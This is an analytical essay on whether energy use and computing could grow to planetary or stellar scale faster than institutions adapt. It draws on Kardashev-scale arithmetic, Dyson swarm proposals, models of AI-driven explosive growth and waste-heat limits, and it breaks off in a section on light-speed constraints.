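# Could planetary- and stellar-scale computation and engineering outrun the institutions that must govern them?

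## The scales involved and the argument in four premises

Planetary-scale engineering is construction and computing that would need the resources of a whole planet, such as all the sunlight that falls on it. Stellar-scale engineering would need the output of a star. Humanity has reached neither scale, but some scientists and technology entrepreneurs expect energy use and computing to keep growing until it does. According to an old argument, technology on this path can grow faster than people, laws and governments adapt, until nobody can steer it.

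Capability here means what a society's technology can do, measured where possible by the energy or computation the society can use. An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the people or bodies that apply them, such as a law, a regulator, a treaty or a professional norm. Capability outruns institutions when it grows so fast or so large that institutions can no longer change the outcome in time.

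### Power on three scales

Power, the rate at which a society uses energy, is the easiest part of capability to measure. World energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), which Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, converts to an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power in sunlight, about 1.74 × 10^17 watts according to *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025). That total is the 1,361 watts reaching each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance, multiplied by the area of Earth's disc, about 1.27 × 10^14 square metres. Multiplying the same 1,361 watts by the area of a sphere around the Sun with a radius equal to Earth's distance gives the Sun's total output, which *IAU 2015 Resolution B3 on Recommended Nominal Conversion Constants* (2015), a standard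 of the International Astronomical Union, sets at 3.83 × 10^26 watts. This is about 20 trillion times what humanity uses and two billion times the sunlight Earth receives, so the step from planet to star is far larger than the step from today's energy use to the planet's sunlight.

The usual yardstick for these steps is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. A Type II civilization commanded the output of its star, and a Type III civilization that of its galaxy. Kardashev defined Type I as a civilization near the level of Earth at the time, at 4 × 10^12 watts. Type I is now commonly taken to mean commanding all the sunlight a planet receives, a reading that Gurses, relying on an earlier review, dates to 1994 at the earliest.

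The astronomer Carl Sagan spaced the types evenly, a factor of ten billion apart, and allowed decimals between them. In the form that Gurses uses,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Type I then falls at 10^16 watts, Type II at 10^26 and Type III at 10^36, and humanity stands at K = 0.73. This does not mean that humanity is 73% of the way to Type I. The scale is logarithmic, and the missing 0.27 stands for a factor of about 500. Nor do all writers mean the same thing by Type I, since the sunlight reaching Earth is about 17 times Sagan's 10^16 watts. Any date for "reaching Type I" depends on which definition its author chose.

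A more serious difficulty is that the scale counts watts regardless of their use. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilization that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that computes with it. This matters because computing has grown mostly through greater efficiency, not extra power. World energy demand rose six-fold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Gurses estimates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, a factor of about 500 billion. Data centres account for only 0.7% of humanity's energy supply. Computing could therefore transform a society while barely changing its Kardashev rating.

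*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates the upper end by multiplying power by the efficiency of present hardware, taken as 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule. Using all of the Sun's output for computing would give 3.8 × 10^38 operations per second. If one human brain performs 10^16 operations per second (a rough estimate at best), that equals 3.8 × 10^22 brains, compared with a world population of about eight billion.

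These numbers now appear in business plans. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* reports that Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has said several times that humanity should become at least a Type II civilization. The article itself calls the scale a crude guide to the limits of growth and a poor goal.

### Dyson swarms and Matrioshka brains

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a civilization with an exponentially growing energy supply might end up surrounding its star with artificial structures. He meant a "swarm of objects" on independent orbits and thought a solid shell, the "Dyson sphere" of popular accounts, mechanically impossible, as Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres*. A star's gravity exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and a small push would set it drifting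 towards the star. The shell would also buckle. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that together capture much of a star's light, avoids both problems because each collector has its own orbit.

A Matrioshka brain is a Dyson swarm for computing, named after Russian nesting dolls. The programmer Robert Bradbury developed the idea, and his *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) described computers arranged as shells around a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight and radiates its waste heat only outwards. That heat powers the next shell, which runs cooler and heats the one beyond it, and so on until the outermost shell radiates at close to the temperature of empty space. Bradbury acknowledged in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999) that the cooler shells need more and more radiator material.

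Nesting may not be worthwhile. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out the limits on such machines and found that extra shells give little or no advantage for computation. The best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot swarm. This counts against Bradbury's design, but much less against the possibility of computing on the scale of a star, since a single layer of computers could also use most of a star's light.

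No such structure exists. Wright estimates that humanity has put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to block roughly one part in 10^19 of the Sun's light. A shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take about as much material as Earth contains. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) expect that builders of a swarm would have to take apart inner planets to get the material.

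Astronomers have not found a Dyson swarm elsewhere either. A swarm would have to shed the energy it absorbs, so it would glow in the infrared. Project Hephaistos searched for that glow among some five million stars and produced a short list of candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the infrared light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) covers nine candidates and reports strong or marginal signs of such contamination in seven. The Webb images have since explained one of the other two. The last remains unexplained, but that alone is weak evidence for a Dyson swarm.

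### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

How long it takes to grow by a large multiple, such as 500 or 20 trillion, depends on how growth proceeds. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the time a quantity takes to double is also constant. For a yearly growth rate g, this doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or approximately 70 divided by the percentage. The six-fold rise in energy demand over 75 years averages 2.4% a year, a doubling time of 29 years. Supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in 41 years.

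In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This can happen when a technology speeds up its own improvement, as when computers help to design better computers. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, but nothing real becomes infinite, so real growth must depart from the formula before then. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. This flattening is called saturation.

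All three quantities in the table start at 1 and grow by about 1% in the first year, the rate Kardashev assumed for energy use. Their formulas are 1.01^t, 100/(100 − t) and 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/90)), with t in years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 20 | no value after year 100 | 7.6 |
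| 500 | 145 | no value after year 100 | 9.7 |

The exponential quantity doubles every 70 years as long as the pattern lasts. The hyperbolic one doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then after another 12.5. The logistic one doubles only three times, taking 73, 88 and then 161 years.

The exponential and logistic columns agree to the first decimal place for half a century, so someone with only those fifty years of data could not tell whether a ceiling lay ahead or how high it was. Past growth is therefore weak evidence about where growth stops, and forecasters have to bring in physics or economics. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, for example, expects competition for resources to drive exponential growth in computing until it meets the limits of physics and technology or enters some other regime. This is roughly a logistic curve, but its ceiling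 could be enormously high.

### Three meanings of "outrun"

People who say that technology is outrunning institutions may have quite different failures in mind. Take a hypothetical industry that puts large numbers of power collectors into Earth orbit, where some of them collide and leave debris. (SpaceX's proposed orbital data centres raise similar questions in practice.)

Lag is the time between a technology's effects and the change in rules or habits that deals with them. Suppose governments agree on a debris rule fifteen years after the first collisions. The institutions were late, and people may have suffered harm in the meantime, but the rule still works.

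If every government regulates its own launches promptly and well, but none has the power to limit the total, the problem is a size mismatch. The effects reach beyond any institution's authority, so faster legislation would not help.

Or suppose that a body with full authority does impose a limit, but only after the debris has begun to cause further collisions by itself. Scientific American describes this danger, the Kessler syndrome, as a cascade that could make low Earth orbit unusable. Even ending all launches would then be too late, because it would not clear the orbit.

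Each failure requires different evidence. To show that rules arrive late, a historian needs the date of the effects and the date of the rule. Those dates can't establish a size mismatch, which requires comparing a technology's reach with the legal powers of the bodies that govern it. The claim that correction comes too late to work depends on the reaction delay, which is the time an institution needs to notice a problem, decide and act, and on how much the technology grows during that time. If the delay is ten years, a technology that doubles every 70 years will be about 10% larger when the institution acts, while one that doubles every two years will be 32 times as large. The claim also requires evidence that the damage cannot be reversed. Writers on this subject most often offer a long list of late laws, but lateness alone doesn't show that any of those laws failed.

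### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the argument has four premises:

1. Capability can reach planetary or stellar scale quickly by historical standards.
2. Its growth does not level off first at a point that institutions can handle.
3. People and institutions adapt more slowly than capability grows, or on too small a scale.
4. A gap left open for long enough causes a loss of control that cannot be undone.

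If all four premises are true, a society that stays on this path ends up with technology it cannot govern. The first three are empirical and the fourth is only partly so. Nobody can check the first two directly yet, because they concern the future.

The claim about speed would fail if a shortage of materials, energy or money kept doubling times long, or if the structures were impossible to build. Planets and stars need separate treatment because an obstacle to building a Dyson swarm would not prevent the use of a large share of Earth's sunlight. A sensible standard for "quickly" is the time that major institutions have taken to form, which is usually decades and sometimes centuries.

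The premise about levelling off is compatible with growth eventually stopping, as it must on a finite planet or around a single star. A limit set by heat, cost or lack of demand would refute the premise only if it stopped growth while existing institutions, or modest extensions of them, could still cope.

History offers the most direct test of the premise that institutions adapt too slowly or on too small a scale. A counterexample must be an institution that both acted in time and had enough reach. A few such cases would show that failure is not inevitable. Refuting the premise as a general expectation would require evidence that institutions usually meet both conditions with technologies that grow fast and cross borders, or that new tools speed up rule-making as much as they speed up the technology.

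The premise about permanent loss of control makes a causal claim that researchers can test by checking whether control returned in cases where a gap stayed open for decades. Loss of control is better defined as runaway change, meaning technological change that continues although those affected want it altered and are trying to alter it, than as irreversible change, since people would not want to reverse every permanent change. "Long enough" is harder to define. Unless defenders of the premise name a period in advance, they can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the gap had not yet lasted long enough.

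The premises also differ in how much the argument would weaken if each one failed. If growth reaches planetary scale but never stellar scale, a smaller version of the argument still holds. If gaps do open but control can always be recovered, the argument is about delay and the harm it causes, which may be very great, rather than about permanent loss of control.

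## How soon growth could reach planetary and stellar scale

### The time to a threshold

If energy use grows exponentially, the time it takes to reach a threshold depends on how many times larger the threshold is than present use, and on the growth rate. Present use D₀ becomes D₀e^(rt) after t years of growth at rate r. Setting that equal to a threshold L and solving for t gives

t = k / r, with k = ln(L / D₀).

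(Here r is a continuous rate. At 3% it hardly differs from the yearly percentage, while a continuous 15% amounts to about 16% a year.)

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, start from a world energy use of 633 exajoules a year. Their calculations imply that energy use would have to double 13 times to match all the sunlight reaching Earth and 44 times to match the Sun's total output. The table shows roughly how long that would take at four growth rates from their paper.

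| Growth rate | Origin of the rate | Doubling time | Years to Earth's sunlight | Years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Kardashev's assumption in 1964 | 69 years | 900 | 3,100 |
| 2.1% | world energy use, 1964 to 2024 | 32 years | 420 | 1,400 |
| 3% | roughly the recent growth of electricity use | 23 years | 300 | 1,000 |
| 15% | data-centre capacity over the last five years | 4.6 years | 60 | 200 |

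Because k is a logarithm, errors in the threshold have little effect on how long it takes to reach it. At 3% growth, if the Sun were a thousand times brighter, reaching the threshold would take only 230 years longer. But halving the growth rate doubles all the times in the table. Exponential growth also concentrates construction near the end, so at 3%, society would build half of its energy supply in the last 23 years before reaching the threshold.

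If energy use keeps growing at the rate it has sustained for sixty years, humanity will use as much power as Earth receives in sunlight in about four centuries, and as much as the Sun emits in about fourteen. Both periods are long compared with the time major institutions take to form. Of the growth rates in the table, only the 15% rate would bring humanity to the Sun's output within a couple of centuries.

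The 15% growth rate applies to a very small part of the energy system. Nachtrieb and Smith call it the growth of AI's electricity demand, but the underlying data are for the capacity of the world's data centres, which also do much other computing. They put data centres' share of world electricity at 1.5% in 2024, or about 1.7 exajoules. Starting from this base instead of 633 exajoules delays the thresholds by only ln(633/1.7)/0.15, or about 40 years.

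A better objection is that the growth rate may not last. A quantity growing 15% a year roughly doubles in five years. Growing from 1.7 exajoules to the Sun's output would take more than fifty doublings, and five years of data are no evidence that the rate could last that long. Nachtrieb and Smith take the growth rates as inputs to their model and do not try to show that they could last. They list several things that might slow AI's demand, including electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training text. Some of their dates are also imprecise. They expect AI's electricity use to equal everyone else's by about 2050, but if AI's use grows 15% a year and the rest grows 3%, that would happen in the late 2050s.

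In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, AI's energy demand grows at 15% a year and all other demand at 2%. Solar panels cover Earth's surface by about 2100, and by 2200 humanity has used up the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's growth continues. Nachtrieb works at the MIT Sloan School of Business and Smith at Blue Origin, a rocket company that stands to gain if others accept that conclusion. This interest doesn't affect the algebra, which is sound, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of the choice of 15%.

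### Taking Mercury apart

The number of available workers limits how quickly power stations can be built. To sustain growth far above the historical rate, machines would have to build more machines and put most of their output into further production.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how fast such machines could build a Dyson swarm. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations, and needed the swarm to collect energy for launching probes to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to show that the launches would take only about six hours of the Sun's output.

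They would take the material from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is ample for their collectors, which are large thin-film mirrors that concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. In a later talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, because the alternative is to assume that engineers will invent materials good enough to make it unnecessary.

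Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the builders start with only one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on the collectors becomes usable power on Mercury. A tenth of that power launches material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing the material or is lost. The original panels alone would need nearly 200 trillion years to take the planet apart.

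Power grows much faster if new collectors send their output back to Mercury to lift more material. In five years, the first square kilometre of panels can lift enough material for almost 700 square kilometres of collectors, if half of the material is usable. Armstrong and Sandberg allow another five years to turn each batch into working collectors in the right orbit. At first the power rises in five-year steps, but these soon blend into steady exponential growth with a doubling time of roughly eight months. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The final batch of collectors would reach orbit about five years later.

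This result depends far more on processing time than on the efficiencies. By a rough recalculation, if each unit of sunlight lifted only a tenth as much material, the job would take about 50 years instead of 31. If each batch took 50 years to process instead of five, it would take more than two centuries.

The result depends most on the assumption of full automation. Armstrong and Sandberg count the energy that mines, refineries and launchers use, but they make no separate allowance for the material and effort of building more of them. That equipment would also have to double about every eight months, on a planet where nobody has ever built anything. They defend the assumption by arguing that living things already copy themselves from raw materials, that people have generally managed to imitate nature eventually, and that NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980. But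 they also cite a design from the same year for a self-replicating space probe that would have needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly.

The starting date of the 31 years is also unknown. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and the necessary AI to become available "over the next few millennia". They credit the idea for the calculation to an unpublished analysis by Bradbury. His design for a Matrioshka brain also depended on a technology that did not yet exist, nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules.

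By this calculation, a society with machines that can reproduce themselves from rock could go within decades from using as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight to using the Sun's entire output, rather than taking the centuries one might infer from the growth table. How soon stellar scale could arrive then depends mainly on when industry can reproduce itself without people, a question economists have studied in some detail.

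### Population growth and the year 2026

Economic history offers some evidence that growth can accelerate for a very long time. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Mora and Amiot, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They thought a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate, because people cooperate and pass on solutions to their problems.

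If the percentage rate is proportional to the population N, then

dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1 / (a(T − t)),

where a is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the exponent that best fitted the data was indeed close to 2. T fell in late 2026.

Von Foerster chose Friday 13 November as a joke. It was his birthday, and the margin of error was about five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster expected social or biological limits to act as a "people-stat", a sort of thermostat that would keep the population from becoming infinite, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*.

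The formula matched world population well for decades. A 1987 follow-up paper listed by Umpleby is titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the start of population falling behind the formula to about 1993. By then the mechanism had been failing for thirty years. The formula implies a growth rate of 1/(T − t), which rises from about 1.5% in 1960 to 3% by 1993, but Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that actual population growth had peaked in the early 1960s. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," Cohen said. The world now has about 8.3 billion people, and the birth rate is a little under half its 1960 level.

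Anyone who judges a growth model by its fit can miss a slowdown. Population had been slightly above the model's curve, so growth slowed for three decades before the total fell below it.

The economist Michael Kremer explained the pattern more explicitly in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology meant more food and therefore more people, who had still more ideas. Kremer supported this with a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another, and by 1500 larger landmasses generally had denser populations and more advanced technology.

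Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disputed the long-run evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that most population figures for the ancient world are little better than guesses and cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly. A few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and then the Industrial Revolution, would leave much the same record. If growth follows a smooth law, acceleration should resume almost by default once whatever interrupted it goes away, but if growth came in jumps, we can learn very little from the past about when to expect another or how large it would be.

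### Machines in place of people

Kremer's loop broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI might restore it, because a society that can manufacture its workers and researchers can turn extra output directly into more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research organisation Epoch, identifies this as one of three ways AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. The other two are a rapid expansion of the AI workforce and a burst of output from automating many tasks in a short time.

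Fully automating production would let machines copy themselves, and automating research would let them improve themselves. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic literature, conclude that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth even if humans still did the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it alone.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast an economy of self-copying machines could grow. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. His data come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from records of the equipment each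 industry holds. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which the industries together could reproduce themselves if they reinvested everything. If machines were the only product and could build 80% of their own number each year after replacing worn-out ones, the stock would grow by 80% a year. With hundreds of industries, he also has to find the mix of steel, machine tools, electricity and other products that allows the fastest growth.

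Binder finds that an economy with robot workers could double its physical output about once a year. He argues that present economies grow much more slowly mainly because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them. Societies therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Robots would supply the missing workers cheaply. A robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour pays for itself in a thousand hours, or about six weeks of continuous operation.

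The technical version of his analysis, *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), tests the result against several complications. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive and equipment ran only as many hours as it does today, output would still double in just over two years. Poorer metal ores would barely slow growth. Construction delays would slow it more, since output could otherwise more than double during a two-year project, but the economy would still double in under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

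Growth would start more slowly than this, because today's economy has few robots and makes the wrong mix of goods. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

The input-output method has a respectable record. Its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy still worked in much the same way in 1950, whereas Binder applies tables from factories staffed by people to an economy without human workers. Averages over whole industries can also hide a single component that is hard to make. One commenter on the technical version suggested advanced computer chips, whose production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the total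 to delay growth for long, but acknowledged that he had not investigated the question in detail.

If machines also take over research, growth might accelerate instead of merely being fast. Whether it does depends on a race between two effects: better technology provides more resources for research, while new ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard equation for this,

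dQ/dt = qR / Q²,

where Q is the stock of ideas, R the resources that go into research and q a constant. Dividing both sides by Q gives the percentage growth rate of ideas, qR/Q³. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, then, research needs eight times the resources to keep progress going at the same rate. If a doubling of ideas makes the economy rich enough to supply more than eight times the resources, growth speeds up. Otherwise it slows down.

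Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to many fields of research that feed one another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere makes growth hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity within six years. The six years are best read as the time until some limit outside the model constrains growth.

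### Bottlenecks

Most economists who doubt these forecasts point to tasks that machines cannot speed up, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Many tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so being infinitely good at one does not make up for being slow at the rest. Instant architectural drawings, for example, do not get a house built any sooner if the bricklayers are fully booked.

Jones and Tonetti measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when more of one task does little to make up for less of another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. If σ is below 1, total output rises by a factor of

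(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might account for a third of the economy. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by half if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple. The projected gain therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate from past data.

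Binder replies that displaced workers would move to the tasks that still need people. If that were one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twenty-fold before the economy ran short of workers. He expects the last task to be automated by then. This argument works against the simple formula, which holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, but less well against Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, where workers do move to those tasks and growth is slow mainly because automation proceeds slowly.

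Jones and Tonetti simulate economic growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, where they estimate that machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they perform, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

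These numbers are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they estimated how many tasks industries had automated in the past by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point advantage of machines in American business falls to 0.1 points.

Some research steps have to happen in sequence, which can limit how much extra researchers speed up technology. Most growth models have no such limit, so enough researchers can make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He observes that a robot factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because somebody has to try an improvement and see the result before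 planning the next one. A million AI researchers are also worth little more than a thousand if they mostly repeat one another's work. Growth still explodes if methods for dividing up research improve quickly, but if they improve slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which is the case. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem to see when the extra ones stop helping.

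Growth models also tend to leave out institutions. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes bottlenecks between human and machine work, but the published version omits regulations that keep machines out of jobs such as lawyer and judge. Slow adoption by organizations would add delay. Binder accepts that rules would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that they could stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. In Forethought's 2026 interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he also discusses why competition makes restraint unstable.

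So the disagreement is largely about whether full automation will happen, and less about what would follow. Binder thinks economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that machines will not take over all the work. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes when machines do take it all over. Binder does not claim to know when AGI will arrive, and he mentions both 2030 and 2050 as possibilities.

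By the formula t = k/r, the time to reach either scale depends heavily on the growth rate. If energy use grows as fast as output and waste heat is ignored, an economy that doubled every year would use as much power as Earth receives in sunlight after 13 years and as much as the Sun emits after 44. With a doubling time of two years, those figures become 26 and 88 years. At the 2.5% growth that Jones and Tonetti find for 2075 in their slower simulation, they are about 360 and 1,200 years. The short times extrapolate Binder's estimate much further than he does, since he expects new technology to make his 2017 tables obsolete within a few doublings. But they are short enough that even a large error would leave planetary scale within a human lifetime.

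Economic statistics may give little warning of which course the world is on. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which they never do quite everything. Dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because someone who wants to do damage has to break only one link in the chain, for example by using an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system.

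## Whether growth must level off

Growth in energy use must eventually end, so the argument's second premise depends on whether it ends while institutions can still cope.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A power station releases some of it as heat immediately, and the electricity it sells turns into heat in motors, lamps and computers. Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, the heat a surface radiates each second is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet that has to shed more heat must become warmer.

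Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance as

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the sunlight arriving at Earth, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by four spreads the light that falls on Earth's disc over its whole surface. Q is the waste heat per square metre, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. The factor τ, about 0.6 for Earth, allows for the atmosphere, which sends part of the radiation back to the ground. Without waste heat, T is 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. Waste heat raises it by

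ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1],

where 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre.

Waste heat, Q, is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added have an effect nearly 70 times as large. But waste heat would remain even if every power station stopped emitting carbon dioxide, and it grows as fast as energy use does.

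Balbi and Lingam consider several danger levels of warming. Some ecological models suggest rapid warming of 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, large regions would be too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, Earth would start losing its water to space. Nachtrieb and Smith use a cruder limit, the boiling point of water. The table applies the formula to all four levels, starting from today's energy use.

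| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 | 550 | 630 | 300 | 210 | 42 |
| 12 °C | 42 | 1,100 | 700 | 330 | 230 | 47 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 4,600 | 840 | 400 | 280 | 56 |
| 85 °C (water boils) | 432 | 11,600 | 940 | 450 | 310 | 62 |

The six-degree level corresponds to about 10^16 watts, which is Type I on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. A society that reached Type I by generating this much power on Earth from nuclear fusion would be in serious trouble from the warming.

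The model is very simple, with one temperature for the whole planet, a fixed share of sunlight reflected and no change in the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam checked it against published climate simulations for the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so it probably underestimates the warming. Such errors have little effect on the dates, because the time to reach a threshold depends on the threshold's logarithm. Even a tenfold cut in waste heat would delay the date by only 110 years at 2.1% growth.

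Balbi and Lingam also calculate how long a planet could stay habitable if it started at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances where liquid water can exist, and warmed to the limit at the inner edge. They find less than 1,000 years at 1% growth, and a final Kardashev rating of 0.85 to 0.9. These figures need caution because they seem to contain a units error. For the Sun, the two edges differ by about 900 watts per square metre, and the paper's formulas then give about 1,350 years and a rating of 1.17. The temperature calculation in the table does not have this problem.

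Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, set a much stricter limit of one watt per square metre, which they admit is arbitrary. They equate it with 127 trillion watts and expect 2% growth to reach it within a century. But they calculate this total from the area of Earth's disc, which is a quarter of its surface area. Over the whole surface, the limit is 510 trillion watts, and 2% growth would take 170 years to reach it.

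Solar power collected on the ground adds less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels warm the planet mainly because they are darker than what they cover. If they were perfectly black, the extra heat would be 30% of the power they collected. At 2.1% growth, that would postpone six degrees of warming by about 60 years. But a planet covered in such panels would be 27 °C warmer and have no more sunlight to collect. All the power beamed down from orbit would be extra heat, because Earth would not otherwise have received it.

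A society that approaches the heat limit could let its energy use level off or shrink. It could also reflect more sunlight, using particles in the air or shades in space, although shading Earth would leave less light for solar panels. Balbi and Lingam's other option is to move energy-intensive industry off the planet, into open space or onto lifeless worlds, where it could shed heat over a far larger area. They leave open whether a society could do this before the heat harmed it. Moving industry off the planet also wouldn't slow growth, and it would turn a planetary society into one that builds on the scale of its star.

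Power stations stop when fuel runs out, whether or not anyone has planned for it, but excess heat does not stop them. Physics determines how much heat is dangerous, but growth continues until a law or treaty limits the total, because a station's owner keeps the income while the whole planet shares the warming.

Institutions might have little time to respond. At 2.1% growth, waste heat would take 87 years to go from causing one degree of warming to causing six. At 15% growth it would take 12 years, less time than many treaties take.

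### Light speed and the limit on computing

Industry in space would escape Earth's heat limit, and a society that had used up the Sun's output could spread to other stars. Light speed eventually ends exponential growth there too. If stars are spread evenly, energy use that grows at a rate r needs a volume of space that also grows at r. Volume increases with the cube of the radius X, so the radius has to grow at r/3, and the frontier moves outwards at a speed of

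dX/dt = rX/3.

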